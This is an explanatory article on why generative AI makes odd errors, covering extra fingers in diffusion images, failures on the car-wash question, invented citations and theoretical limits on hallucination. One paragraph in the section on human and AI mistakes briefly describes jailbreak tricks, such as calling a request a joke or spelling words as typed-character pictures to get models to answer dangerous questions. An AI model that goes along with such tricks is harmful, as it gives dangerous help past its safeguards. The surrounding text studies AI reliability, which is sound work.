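# Unpredictable errors of generative AI, and why small mistakes matter where safety is at stake

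## What kinds of mistakes do generative AI systems make?

Generative artificial intelligence is software that produces new text, images, sound or video after training on a very large collection of examples. Someone types a request and gets back an essay, a picture of a scene that never happened, or a summary of a meeting. Most of these outputs are good enough to use, but occasionally one contains a mistake that a person who could do the rest of the work would be unlikely to make. Such a mistake does little harm in an advertisement, but it may kill someone in a hospital or an aircraft.

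Generative AI systems make mistakes in both images and advice. One AI-generated picture shows a man holding a banana in an ordinary scene, but his left hand has an extra finger. *SalArt-VQA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses this picture to introduce a collection of visibly flawed AI images. In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four chatbots in the original post recommended walking, which leaves the car at home. *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* (Wunderlich, 2026) then put the question to 53 systems ten times each, and only five answered correctly across the repeated trials.

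### How a generative model produces an output

A generative model learns probabilities from examples and then samples from them. A language model works with tokens, which are words or parts of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the text so far. The program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the tokens that actually came next in the examples get high probabilities. Further training makes the kinds of answers that human raters approve of more likely.

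The car-wash question illustrates this in practice. Researchers can read the probabilities off models whose internal numbers are public, and Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did so for seven models in *The Model Says Walk*. They took the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of "walk" and the probability of "drive", so a positive score favours walking. Six of the seven models had positive scores on every phrasing of the question, with averages between 2.2 and 13.8. A score of 2.2 means odds of about nine to one, so a program drawing between the two words would print "drive" roughly once in ten attempts. At 13.8 the odds are near a million to one.

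Li, Zhang and colleagues then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and compared the results with questions about going to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. The curve for trips that required the car had the same shape as the coffee-shop curve, shifted towards driving by a roughly constant amount. The six failing models switched to "drive" only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres, whereas they would have favoured it at every distance if the need to bring the car had determined the answer. The researchers limit their claim to behaviour and do not say what happens inside the model. Still, one would expect this curve if the short distance and the need for the car each shifted the probabilities and the stronger influence decided the answer, not if the model first checked whether the plan could work.

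Image generators sample too, though not word by word. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture remains. *Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives a training rule that covers both diffusion models and the closely related flow-matching models. Training mixes a clean image x₁ with a sample of pure noise x₀ to make an intermediate state xₜ. From xₜ, the model predicts the direction that leads from noise to image, which in the simplest variant is x₁ − x₀. Training reduces the squared difference between the predicted and true directions, averaged over many images, noise samples and mixtures. To make a new picture, the program starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted directions. The rule rewards only closeness to the training pictures, and it includes no check on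 the number of fingers or the course of a nerve.

Developers can add an external check, such as a web search or a second model that inspects the output, but the second model may be unreliable at this. Zhang and colleagues tested 20 systems that answer questions about pictures. The most sensitive one reported a defect in 99.4% of the flawed images, but it identified both the location and the nature of the defect in only 53.3%. It also reported defects in about half of a set of real photographs without any, while human raters were right almost every time.

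### Four kinds of error

The extra finger is an impossible structure, meaning something that could not exist or hold together as drawn. Zhang and colleagues gathered most of their flawed images by giving recent generators ordinary captions, without asking for defects. They sorted the results into wrong numbers of repeated parts, parts that merge or separate, single parts that look smeared or collapsed, bodies put together implausibly, and scenes that break the rules of physics, reflection or writing. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) presents an earlier, partly overlapping scheme based on generators from 2024. It adds objects that could not serve their purpose and people shown in ways that would seem odd in their society.

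This kind of error is especially easy to see in medical drawings, because the correct anatomy is known in detail. *A Validity Analysis of Text-to-Image Generative Artificial Intelligence Models for Craniofacial Anatomy* describes nerves and arteries that leave the body and spread into the surrounding space like the branches of a tree. In *Limitations of Artificial Intelligence Generated Images for Hand Surgery Patient Education*, Duggan, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) asked six generators for labelled pictures of five hand operations and graded 1,500 results. Four of the six earned nearly full marks for detail and clarity, but the best of them averaged only 0.80 out of 2 for anatomical accuracy, and 99.8% of all the images contained some anatomy that does not exist. That percentage can't be assumed to hold for everyday pictures, because the task was hard, the generators are no longer new,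 and a single nonexistent blood vessel was enough to count. The more useful finding is that a sharp image is no evidence of accurate anatomy. A correct finger count is no evidence either. *Dall-E in hand surgery* describes a drawing by OpenAI's GPT-4o that had the right number of digits but misspelt labels and misplaced tendons.

In text, generative AI systems can invent facts. The clearest example is a reference to a publication that does not exist. Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing* reports that researchers at the Korea Institute of Science and Technology Information withdrew a paper containing eleven such references. It also cites a Columbia University study of PubMed, a database of medical and life-science research, which found fabricated references in one paper in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, up from one in 2,828 in 2023. These figures include only fabricated references that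 authors, reviewers and editors missed, so they do not measure the rate at which language models invent references, which could be much higher. The increase also reflects how many more authors now write with such tools.

In a third kind of error, the output is possible and mostly true but has something missing or added. *Artificial intelligence in biomedical visualization and education* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reviews 15 tests of AI-made anatomical pictures, most of them with older models. The tests repeatedly produced attractive images that omitted important features. The craniofacial study also found additions, such as flesh and skin on the nose in what should have been a side view of bare skull bones. Language models can, in effect, add a condition that a question does not contain. Li, Zhang and colleagues wrote pairs of questions in which a small edit, such as changing a couch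 to a lamp, removes a practical obstacle. After the edit, ten language models still chose the option suited to the obstacle in 12% to 39% of trials, compared with about 10% for human raters.

The car-wash answer is an example of a fourth kind of mistake, in which a system that succeeds on hard questions fails an easy one. Language models now solve difficult mathematical problems and write working programs. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) built 1,145 questions whose flaw a child could spot, such as how to carry water in a slotted spoon or light a lighter 50 metres under water. Each question included numbers that could prompt a calculation. A correct answer had to point out the impossibility and offer no plan that ignored it. The best of twelve models, Claude Opus 4.7, did this on 54.8% of the questions, and eight of the twelve stayed below 30%. Wu and colleagues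 selected questions that a strong model had already failed, so the scores don't measure error rates in daily use.

In a follow-up, the researchers removed the misleading task and asked about the underlying fact, which the models could usually supply. These systems would have passed a test of knowledge alone. Yet one model, GLM-5.1, went ahead with the impossible task in 86.2% of the cases where its answer had mentioned the problem. AJMC (2026), the news service of a managed-care journal, also reports a test in which chatbots missed easy items as often as hard ones.

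### Human errors and software faults

People also make mistakes constantly, but institutions have learned to manage them because human errors follow patterns, as Schneier and Sanders (2025) explain in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, an essay in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. Human errors tend to come at the edge of what a person knows. They cluster, so someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get the next one wrong too. People make more mistakes when they are tired or distracted. They also show signs of their ignorance, and someone who is bad at calculus will often admit it. Safeguards make use of these patterns. Casinos rotate their dealers, and hospital staff mark the limb before an operation and count the instruments afterward.

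Schneier and Sanders argue that language models' errors lack these regularities. The errors occur at seemingly random times and are spread fairly evenly across subjects, so a model might be as likely to get calculus wrong as to propose that cabbages eat goats. Its wording is equally confident whether the content is right or absurd. To use a model for a business problem, they write, the user must be sure not only that it can handle the factors that make a product profitable, but also that it "won't forget what money is". On this view, the errors are hard to guard against more because they are odd than because they are frequent or serious.

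The essay relies on examples and contains no measurements. Its claim about confidence is stronger than its claim that errors are evenly spread. The latter looks overstated, since Li, Zhang and colleagues found errors concentrated in questions of the car-wash type, where some object has to be at the destination. But those errors clustered around a type of situation rather than a school subject, so the pattern doesn't much help a user decide what to double-check.

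Schneier and Sanders concede that some of the models' odd behavior resembles that of people. A small change in the wording of a request can change a model's answer completely, and pollsters see the same effect in people. Language models lean towards names that were common in their training data, much as people use the first example that comes to mind. They lose track of material in the middle of long documents. Some of the tricks that get a model to break its rules, such as claiming that a request is only a joke, would also work on a person, but others would not. One group got models to answer dangerous questions by spelling out words as pictures made of typed characters. The essay adds that people rarely make random and incomprehensible mistakes, and that such mistakes often point to a more serious problem. Employers tend not to leave people who behave that way in charge of decisions.

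Two further cases suggest that people also make mistakes that look typical of AI. In 2026, fans of the game Warhammer spotted a six-fingered soldier in an advertisement and suspected AI. Wargamer's *Does a six-fingered Space Marine point to AI in Warhammer adverts?* reports the publisher's reply that a human artist had made a photo-editing error. People also get the car-wash question wrong. In Wunderlich's test, 71.5% of a control group of 10,000 people chose to drive. Some of the rest may have clicked without reading, but nearly three in ten is too many to ignore.

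A fault in ordinary software, by contrast, is a wrong or missing instruction, and the same input under the same conditions usually causes the same failure. A programmer can therefore reproduce the failure, trace it to a line of code, correct the line and run the input again. Some faults are harder to reproduce because they depend on timing or on what else the computer is doing.

Intermittent errors are normal in generative models. No line of code contains the advice to walk to the car wash, and a tester who looks for the error may not see it again. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning (2026)* reports twenty runs of the car-wash question under one unchanged set of instructions. Six were correct, so a tester who tried it once would have had a 30% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Under a second set of instructions all twenty runs failed, and under a third, much shorter set all twenty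 succeeded, as did a further hundred. A sampled error can therefore recur as reliably as a software fault, appear intermittently, or not appear at all, depending on text that the user may never see. Image generators also vary between runs. Duggan and colleagues ran each request 50 times per generator and got a different picture every time, nearly always with invented anatomy.

Engineers can remove the randomness by always choosing the most probable token or by reusing the same starting noise. The same input then usually reproduces the error, but this does not give engineers a line of code to correct, and a slightly reworded request may still give a different result.

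### Hallucination, confabulation and aberrant error

"Hallucination" is the usual word for output that looks realistic or reads fluently but is false, impossible or unsupported by the input. Critics object that in medicine a hallucination is a perception of something that isn't there, whereas a language model perceives nothing. They prefer "confabulation", the clinical term for a false memory that fills a gap without any intent to deceive. This fits somewhat better, although it also implies a mind and a memory. Usage is mixed. Duggan and colleagues use both words in one paragraph, while *Beyond Pattern Recognition*, an article on anatomical illustration, applies "hallucination" to invented body parts.

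An aberrant error is a kind of error that a competent person doing the same task would hardly ever make. Some errors are both aberrant and hallucinations, but others are only one of these. A wrong date in a biography is a hallucination but not aberrant, because a tired historian could have written it. A plan for lighting a lighter under water is aberrant even if every number in it is right. The car-wash answer is a borderline case, given how the control group did.

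A use of an AI system is safety-critical if a failure can kill or seriously injure people. The term describes the use, not the system. Relying on a language model for a drug dose, as a nurse might, is safety-critical, while having the same model write product descriptions for a shop is not.

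## Why do image generators draw hands with the wrong number of fingers?

An image generator turns noise into a picture by following directions that are only approximately right. Experiments on small models have found two kinds of error that can produce extra fingers or limbs. The network smooths over the gaps between distinct kinds of picture, and late in the process it fills in each small patch with almost no information about the rest of the picture. Large commercial generators probably make both errors to some degree, but the experiments do not show how much each contributes to malformed hands.

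### From noise to picture

The mixing of clean pictures with noise during training typically has 1,000 stages. At each stage the result is a weighted sum:

noisy picture = a × clean picture + b × noise, with a² + b² = 1.

The weight a starts close to 1 and falls almost to 0, so the last stage is almost pure noise. The noise consists of independent random numbers from a bell curve, one for each colour value in the picture. The network receives the noisy picture and the stage number. In this version it predicts the noise, whereas in the previous section it predicted the direction from noise to image. One can compute either prediction from the other.

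The program can turn its prediction of the noise into an estimate of the clean picture by subtracting b × the predicted noise from the noisy picture and dividing the result by a. At each stage of generation, it computes this estimate, takes a small step towards it and, in the original version of the method, adds a little fresh noise. The first estimates are vague because a very noisy picture could have come from almost any training example, and the best guess is an average of them all. Broad shapes settle before fine detail does.

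The research literature describes the same procedure through the score function. Let p(x) be the probability density of noisy pictures at one stage, meaning how thickly such pictures lie around a particular picture x. The score function is the gradient of the logarithm of this density:

s(x) = ∇ log p(x).

For every colour value in x, the score gives the direction and strength of the change that would most quickly make the picture more probable. It is not a mark for quality. The score equals minus the expected noise divided by b, so a network that predicts noise has in effect learned the score. If noise has probably made a pixel too bright, the score there is negative and the program darkens the pixel.

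Kamb and Ganguli explain in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2025) that a network that learned the score of its training set exactly could only copy its training pictures. The exact score is a weighted average of pulls towards the training pictures, where each weight is the probability that the current noisy picture came from that training picture. As the noisy picture moves towards one of them, that one's weight rises and its pull gets stronger, until the process ends on an exact copy. Such a model, trained on five-fingered hands, would never draw a sixth finger, because it could only reproduce hands from its training set. Everything original in a generator's output, good or bad, therefore comes from a failure to learn the exact score, so explaining the wrong number of fingers requires knowing how the learned score differs from the exact one.

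### Smoothing over the gaps

A simplified example with invented numbers shows one form. Suppose a "picture" is a single number and the training examples are all either −1 or +1, in equal parts. Near the end of generation the remaining noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, so the noisy values form two narrow clusters with nothing between them. For a noisy value x, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the clean value was +1 as 1 / (1 + e^(−200x)). The best estimate of the clean value is then

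tanh(x / 0.1²) = tanh(100x),

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to +1. The score is (tanh(100x) − x) / 0.01. The estimate is almost a step. At x = −0.05 it is −0.9999, and at x = 0.05 it is already +0.9999.

Neural networks learn gentle slopes more easily than near-vertical ones. Suppose the network has learned tanh(5x) instead of the correct, steeper function. Within the two clusters this makes almost no difference, since tanh(5x) is also about 0.9999 at x = 1. Training hardly penalises the mistake, because almost no noisy training examples fall in the gap where the two functions differ. But a sample that is at 0.05 just before the last step now ends at 0.24, a value unlike anything in the training set. The range of inputs that the last step maps to values between −0.7 and +0.7 is twenty times as wide as it should be. Some samples are still in that range at the last step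 because the slope was already too gentle in the earlier steps, whereas with the correct function almost none would be.

*Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (Aithal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) looks for this effect in real networks. A mode is a cluster of similar examples, and mode interpolation means producing something that lies between two clusters. In the simplest experiment, the researchers trained a model on 50,000 numbers clustered tightly around 1, 2 and 3, then generated 100 million samples. Some landed between neighbouring clusters, where there was no training data. The share of these stray samples fell with more training data, more generation steps and wider gaps between clusters. When the third cluster was moved from 3 to 4, far fewer samples appeared in the wider gap. With 25 clusters in a square grid, the stray samples lay only between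 nearest neighbours.

Aithal and colleagues had designed the distribution themselves, so they could calculate its true score. When they generated samples using this score instead of the network's version, the samples in the gaps disappeared. In this setting, at least, the errors came from what the network had learned, not from the use of random noise.

This explanation is harder to apply to pictures, because the pixel-by-pixel average of two photographs of hands is a blur, not a crisp sixth finger. Aithal and colleagues studied an intermediate case with small black-and-white images. Each image had three columns, reserved for a triangle, a square and a pentagon, and each shape was present with a probability of one half. No training image contained the same shape twice, yet about 5% of the generated images did. Aithal and colleagues argue that the network blends images in its internal description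 of them, not in the pixels. When they plotted the internal numbers in two dimensions, images with two squares lay between images with one square near the top and images with one near the bottom. This evidence is suggestive, but weaker than the test with the true score, because such plots distort distances.

Aithal and colleagues also trained a generator on 5,000 photographs of hands from 190 people, taken against a plain white background. It produced some hands with missing fingers and others with six to eight, although the images were otherwise sharp. This counts against the common explanation that generators draw hands badly because hands in ordinary photographs are small and often half hidden behind objects, since these photographs had neither problem. However, the experiment does not show that smoothing caused the error. The researchers reason by analogy with the two squares and offer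 their account of the extra fingers in large generators as a hypothesis.

### Filling in patches separately

Many image generators use convolutional networks, which compute the change to each pixel from a limited neighbourhood around it and apply the same rule everywhere in the picture. Such a network can't learn the exact score of its training set, because the exact score at one pixel depends on the whole picture. So Kamb and Ganguli worked out the best score it could learn.

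The formula resembles the exact one but uses patches instead of whole pictures. Each small patch of the noisy image moves towards the training patches it most resembles, and patches far apart can move towards different training pictures, so the result is a mosaic. In the simplest example, the training set consists of one entirely black and one entirely white image, and the neighbourhood is three pixels by three. A network that learned the exact score would reproduce one of these images, but the restricted version produces a huge number of black-and-white patterns that resemble neither image as a whole. The patterns are still consistent within each patch, because every pixel has the colour of most pixels in its own three-by-three square.

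Kamb and Ganguli measured the size of the neighbourhood in trained networks and found that it was large at first and shrank to less than about five pixels in the final part of generation. At that point, whether a patch becomes part of a trouser leg can't depend on how many legs the picture already has. As expected, their networks, trained on small pictures of clothing, produced trousers with three legs, tops with three sleeves and shoes with two toes.

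The theory also predicts which pictures will go wrong. Given the same starting noise, the formula and the trained network produce nearly the same image, including any extra trouser legs. For the clothing pictures, the prediction accounted for a median of 90% of the variation in pixel values (r² = 0.90) for one network design and 93% for another. Few explanations of what a neural network does have passed such a specific test.

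Modern generators usually also include attention, which lets distant parts of an image influence one another and which the theory leaves out. Kamb and Ganguli compared their unmodified formula with a published generator that has attention layers and makes small pictures of animals and vehicles. The median r² fell to 0.77, still well above the 0.48 for a formula that only copies training pictures. In many cases the network seemed to have produced a coherent object from part of the mosaic that the formula predicted. Attention thus appears to correct much of the incoherence without removing its source. It is still unclear how much incoherence remains in a large generator, which has many more attention layers and works from a text request.

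The two accounts are compatible. A network could respond to the whole picture and still blend separate hand postures, and a network with perfectly sharp boundaries between postures could still draw the wrong number of fingers because it works patch by patch. Hands would be prone to both errors. Fingers look alike and lie side by side, so a patch with the edge of a fourth finger looks much like a patch with the edge of a sixth. Hand postures also vary continuously, which leaves many neighbouring arrangements to blend. This would explain why generators that draw convincing skin and fingernails still get the number of fingers wrong, since the number depends on the whole hand rather than on local detail.

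### How often the anatomy is wrong

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, measured how often a generator draws hands with the wrong number of fingers. They took a generator trained on faces and trained it further on 5,050 photographs of hands, each with exactly five fingers. Then they generated sets of the same size with different sampling methods. One program set aside images too deformed or blurred to count, and another counted the fingers in the rest. Depending on the sampling method, between 10.8% and 16.2% of all generated images were clear enough to count and had the wrong number of fingers.

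The original method takes 1,000 steps to get from noise to picture. Faster methods, called solvers, take larger steps, and second-order solvers do extra calculation at each step to follow the path more closely. The table gives Fu and colleagues' results for ordinary random starting noise. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Method and number of steps | Wrong count, % of all images | Too deformed to count, % | Wrong count, % of countable images |
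|---|---|---|---|
| First-order solver, 25 | 13.0 | 18.1 | 15.8 |
| First-order solver, 50 | 13.9 | 12.5 | 15.8 |
| First-order solver, 100 | 14.6 | 10.6 | 16.3 |
| Second-order solver, 25 | 14.5 | 9.3 | 16.0 |
| Second-order solver, 50 | 16.0 | 7.2 | 17.2 |
| Second-order solver, 100 | 15.4 | 8.9 | 16.9 |
| Original procedure, 1,000 | 10.8 | 2.4 | 11.0 |

Fu and colleagues conclude that adding steps with the fast solvers tends to improve the pictures but worsen the finger count. The last column suggests that the second effect is smaller than it looks. With the first-order solver, the share of countable hands with the wrong number of fingers barely changes between 25 and 100 steps. Most of the apparent rise comes from hands that were too deformed to count at fewer steps and are now clear enough to count as wrong. Either way, the extra steps made the hands sharper without correcting the number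 of fingers. The 1,000-step procedure did best on both measures but still got about one hand in nine wrong.

The same comparison gave a different result for simpler images. Going from 25 to 100 steps with the first-order solver cut counting errors from 3.5% to 2.3% in a set of triangles, squares and pentagons, and from 10.0% to 8.9% in a set of rendered mugs, apples and clocks. The smoothing account predicts this improvement, because extra steps give a sample caught between clusters more chances to move out. The hands do not follow this pattern, so smoothing near the end of the process is unlikely to be the whole explanation for them. Locality could also contribute, since taking more steps does not widen the neighbourhood that each patch depends on.

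Developers might not notice the problem, because wrong finger counts hardly affect the usual measure of quality. The Fréchet inception distance, or FID, uses a separate network to turn real and generated images into lists of visual features and then compares the statistics of the two sets. A lower number means a closer match. Fu and colleagues found that FID correlated strongly with the share of badly deformed images, at above 0.88. Its relation to wrong counts varied between datasets, and for hands, settings with a better FID tended to produce more wrong counts. A six-fingered hand still has the right skin, shading and fingernails, so the extra finger hardly changes the feature averages.

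Training on images and silhouettes together worked better than adding more steps. Fu and colleagues had the network generate each hand with a mask, a silhouette that marks which pixels belong to the hand. A silhouette has no skin or shadow, so the number of fingers is one of the few things the network can learn from it. Across the fast solvers, the share of images with the wrong number of fingers fell from 13–16% to 10–11%, and the share of deformed images fell to under 5%. FID got worse in every setting, rising from 23–30 to 32–38, so a developer who chose between the two models on FID alone would have kept the one that drew more wrong hands.

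A generator that draws only hands is a research tool, but Fu and colleagues repeated part of the work with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a general text-to-image generator. They used ten prompts for hands to generate another 5,050 images. Sampling steps and solver type affected the errors in much the same way as before, and FID was again a poor guide to wrong finger counts.

Li and colleagues, whose training rule appears in the previous section, built a test called HAF-Bench for pictures of people in ordinary scenes. It has 500 written requests in five equal groups: single body parts, meaningful gestures, body parts touching each other, people handling objects, and full bodies. Google's Gemini 3 Pro judged each picture and was told to report only severe and obvious errors of anatomy. It found them in 41.7% of the pictures from FLUX.1-dev, a generator released in 2024, and in 87.3% of those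 from SDXL, released in 2023.

Human raters were somewhat stricter than the automated judge, finding errors in 45.2% of the FLUX.1-dev pictures and 97.5% of the SDXL pictures. Across all decisions, including comparisons between pairs of pictures, the automated judge's decisions matched the humans' 82% of the time. The automated figures are accurate enough to rank generators, but an individual error rate could be off by a few percentage points. The rate depends at least as much on what the generator is asked to draw. When the same team gave FLUX.1-dev 1,250 descriptions of dancers, acrobats, actors and the like from an independent collection, the error rate was 22.3%, about half the rate on HAF-Bench.

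Li and colleagues also tried to reduce the errors. A common way to improve a generator is to show it two pictures made for the same request and train it towards the better one. The pictures in such a pair usually differ in lighting and composition as well as in hands, so the generator learns little about anatomy from them. In their comparison, this method left the error rate of FLUX.1-dev almost unchanged, at 41.5%. They therefore made pairs that differed in one place, by taking a picture with sound anatomy and damaging a single region, for instance by adding a finger. Eleven annotators kept 10,652 of about 25,000 such pairs. The training gave the damaged region eleven times the weight of the rest of the picture. It also aimed for a fixed margin between good and bad pictures, because widening the margin without limit had harmed the general quality of the images.

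After this training, the error rate fell to 28.9% for FLUX.1-dev and 76.4% for SDXL. Human raters confirmed the improvement, with rates of 26.8% and 85.7%. The trained models still failed in two typical ways. When the original model produced a badly malformed picture from a given starting noise, the trained model often fixed only part of it. When a request called for an exact gesture, such as counting to five on the fingers, the trained model could draw a well-formed hand making the wrong gesture.

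None of these figures covers the leading generators of 2026, which may do considerably better. FLUX.1-dev, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5 all date from 2024 or earlier. The flawed pictures that Zhang and colleagues gathered from recent generators show that such errors still happen, but a collection of failures cannot show how often. The older figures are more useful as evidence about causes. They show that the errors persist when the training photographs are clean, that extra sampling steps do not reliably fix them, and that training aimed at anatomy removes only some of them.

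*ArtifactLens* (Burgess, Abdal and colleagues, 2026) brought together five collections of generated pictures in which people had marked errors in human bodies. In all five, the most frequent label was a type of hand error, which appeared in 23.7% to 63.0% of the pictures. The margin over other body parts was often wide. In one collection, 63.0% of the pictures had an abnormal hand, while the next most common error, an abnormal foot, appeared in 8.0%. The agreement is more convincing because the five teams used different categories and generators, though part of it may reflect where annotators look first.

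### Whether software can catch the errors

If a generator can't avoid drawing bad hands, a program might still discard them before anyone sees them. Aithal and colleagues noticed that, during generation, the estimate of the clean picture settles down in the last steps when the result is normal but keeps changing when the sample lies between clusters. They measured this late change and rejected samples above a threshold. With artificial data, this removed about 95% of the impossible samples and kept at least 95% of the good ones. With hands, it removed 80% of the bad samples and kept 81% of the good ones, in a test on only about 130 images.

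Suppose that 13 of every 100 generated images of hands show the wrong number of fingers. A filter with those rates would discard about 27 images, 10 bad and 17 good, and roughly 3.6% of the remainder would still be wrong. This is a worthwhile improvement for an illustrator, who can generate more images, but it does not guarantee that any single picture is correct. The filter also needs access to the intermediate steps, which users of a commercial service normally do not have.

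A second method is to show the finished picture to a vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images. Burgess and colleagues found that such models miss most errors when given only a list of what to look for. Averaged over the five collections, OpenAI's GPT-4o caught 13.5% of the flawed pictures and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 43.5%. Both models reported too few errors, but when they did report one, they were right about four times out of five.

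Burgess and colleagues then changed the procedure without changing the models. Their system cuts out the relevant part of the picture, enlarges it and checks for one type of error at a time. Before each check, the model receives ten labelled examples that resemble the picture. Another program rewrites the instructions and keeps the versions that score best. At first this program tended to write instructions to report an error only when certain, but the opposite advice worked better. With these changes, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 90.6% of the flawed pictures and GPT-4o caught 86.5%. There were also a few more false alarms, so that about a quarter of Gemini's reports concerned pictures without a labelled error.

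These percentages depend on human labels, and people disagree about which hands are wrong. Ten people each checked 600 of the pictures for hand errors. By majority vote, they found only 61.8% of the errors in the official labels, and 80.9% of the errors they reported were in those labels. They disagreed most about small or dark hands, stylised pictures, and partly hidden fingers, so some of the "missed" errors are matters of opinion. Even so, a person glancing over generated pictures can't be relied on to notice every bad hand, let alone a false structure in a medical scan, where the correct anatomy is less familiar.

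Models newer than GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro have a related weakness. *CDH-Bench* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) isolates it with 300 pairs of pictures, each pairing an ordinary picture with one that breaks an expectation. A hundred of the pairs concern numbers, with oddities such as a hand with six fingers, an animal with extra legs or an everyday object with too many parts. The model sees one picture at a time and answers the same question about both, so a failure on only the odd picture points to the influence of expectation rather than generally poor vision.

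On the counting pairs, GPT-5.4 answered yes-or-no questions correctly for 97% of the ordinary pictures and 61% of the odd ones, where guessing would give about 50%. With four answers to choose from, it scored 90% on the ordinary pictures and 48% on the odd ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro did far better on the odd pictures, scoring 96% on yes-or-no questions and 79% with four answers. On the ordinary pictures it scored 87% and 80%, lower than most rivals, so part of its success on the odd ones may come from a greater tendency to call pictures unusual.

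When GPT-5.4 chose a wrong number for an odd picture, it chose the normal number in 54% of cases. Expectation therefore accounts for many of the mistakes, and the rest may be plain miscounting. Chen and colleagues print the written reasoning of a small model, Qwen3-VL-2B-Thinking, about a person whose right hand has six fingers. The text lists thumb, index, middle, ring and pinky and arrives at five, as a list of finger names would for any picture.

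It is difficult to use one AI system to check another's pictures, because the checker has to find the rare abnormal ones, and these models are least accurate on those. Both systems have also learned from data in which hands normally have five fingers, yet the generator can still draw a hand with six, which the checker may then report as having five.

A program built to count fingers can do much better. For their measurements, Fu and colleagues trained a detector on 2,000 generated hands in which people had marked the fingertips. Its counts matched human judgement on more than 99% of the 500 images checked. But those images showed a single hand in plain view, another program had already removed the deformed hands, and the correct answer was always five. The five-finger rule does not work for a hand wrapped around a cup, and it would reject an accurate picture of someone born with six fingers.

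## Why do language models state false things fluently?

An image generator draws a sixth finger because it has learned its training pictures only approximately. A language model also learns its training text only approximately, but it learns grammar, spelling and tone almost perfectly because they follow patterns that recur in millions of sentences. The birthday of a little-known person follows no pattern and may occur once in the training text or not at all. The model can therefore write a sentence in which everything is correct except the date.

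In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a language model developed in China, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

### Predicting text and stating facts

In the first phase of training, called pretraining, the loss for each token of existing text is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. The losses in a passage add up to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the whole passage. Training adjusts the model to make this total as small as possible on average.

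Suppose a model has to predict the birthday of someone it has no information about. If it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, its loss is ln 365, or about 5.9, whatever the true date is. If it puts 99% on one date and shares the rest among the others, its loss is almost zero when that date is right, but about 10.5 in the other 364 cases out of 365, so the even spread is the better prediction. When the model generates text, however, it draws one of the 365 dates and prints it, with no sign that the others were just as probable. An admission of ignorance is unlikely at that point, because people who write "she was born on" nearly always go on to give a date.

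Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, illustrate how a model that predicts text well can still state falsehoods, using a sentence about someone who ate a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard is useful if it suggests "sandwich" after "tuna", but most such sentences will be false if a program writes them by itself. Kalai and Vempala doubt the common explanation that models make errors because they write one token at a time and get stuck in sentences that have no true ending. One can rewrite any probabilities for whole passages as next-token probabilities, so writing one token at a time makes no statistical difference. It may still matter in practice, because a real network can do only a limited amount of computation per token.

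### Facts that occur only once

Kalai and Vempala prove a lower limit on how often a calibrated pretrained model invents facts. Calibration here concerns how often statements occur in text, not the confidence that a system expresses to its user. For example, the statements that a calibrated model generates with a probability of one in a million each have an average frequency of one in a million in real text. Pretraining pushes models towards calibration, because a model could reduce its loss by rescaling probabilities that were systematically too high or too low.

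Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them give a birthday that the text mentions only once. If one statement is removed at random, there is a 20% chance that the other 999 don't include that person's birthday. A new statement from the same source therefore has about a 20% chance of giving a birthday that isn't in the training text. This method of estimating what a sample has missed goes back to Alan Turing.

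Birthdays that appear in a model's training text make up only about 80% of birthday statements in general. A model that only repeated those birthdays would give them all of its probability, so it would not be calibrated. A calibrated model has to give about 20% to birthdays outside its training text, and it cannot distinguish the true ones from the false ones. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so about 19.9 of the 20 percentage points go to false statements. The 20% is a share of statements rather than people, so Einstein's birthday counts every time it appears.

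The general result holds with a probability of at least 99%:

share of invented facts ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n,

where n is the number of training documents. The last two terms are very small if falsehoods vastly outnumber facts and the training set is large.

The proof assumes that each document contains at most one fact, that every fact in the training text is true, and that the documents are independent samples from a world that doesn't change. Real training text contains errors, which would only raise the share of false statements. The proof also assumes, less safely, that the training text makes no unseen statement more likely to be true than any other. Someone who eats the same lunch every day breaks this assumption, because a model could learn the habit and be right about days it has no record of. Kalai and Vempala also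 prove a version that assumes less about the unseen statements. However, *Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper that extends their work, points out that this version guarantees nothing once the number of training documents exceeds roughly the number of unseen statements per fact.

Kalai and colleagues (2025) extended the result to models that answer questions and to training text that includes "I don't know". For birthdays, they showed that the minimum share of false answers is the share of birthdays seen once in training, less any miscalibration and a margin of 2/364 + (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. If 20% appear once and the model is perfectly calibrated, this guaranteed minimum is 18% with 100 million examples but under 8% with one million. The expected share is still about 20%, and the minimum is lower because it allows for an unlucky sample.

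The theorem does not explain errors in arithmetic, which follows rules, or errors about the capitals of countries, which the training text repeats many times. It also does not explain the fabricated references in scientific papers because, as Kalai and Vempala note, a publication usually appears in several places, such as indexes and its authors' web pages. They suggest that a model may invent references because it has too much else to store in its internal numbers. Invented sentences in a medical transcript also need another explanation, because the recording contains everything needed to check them.

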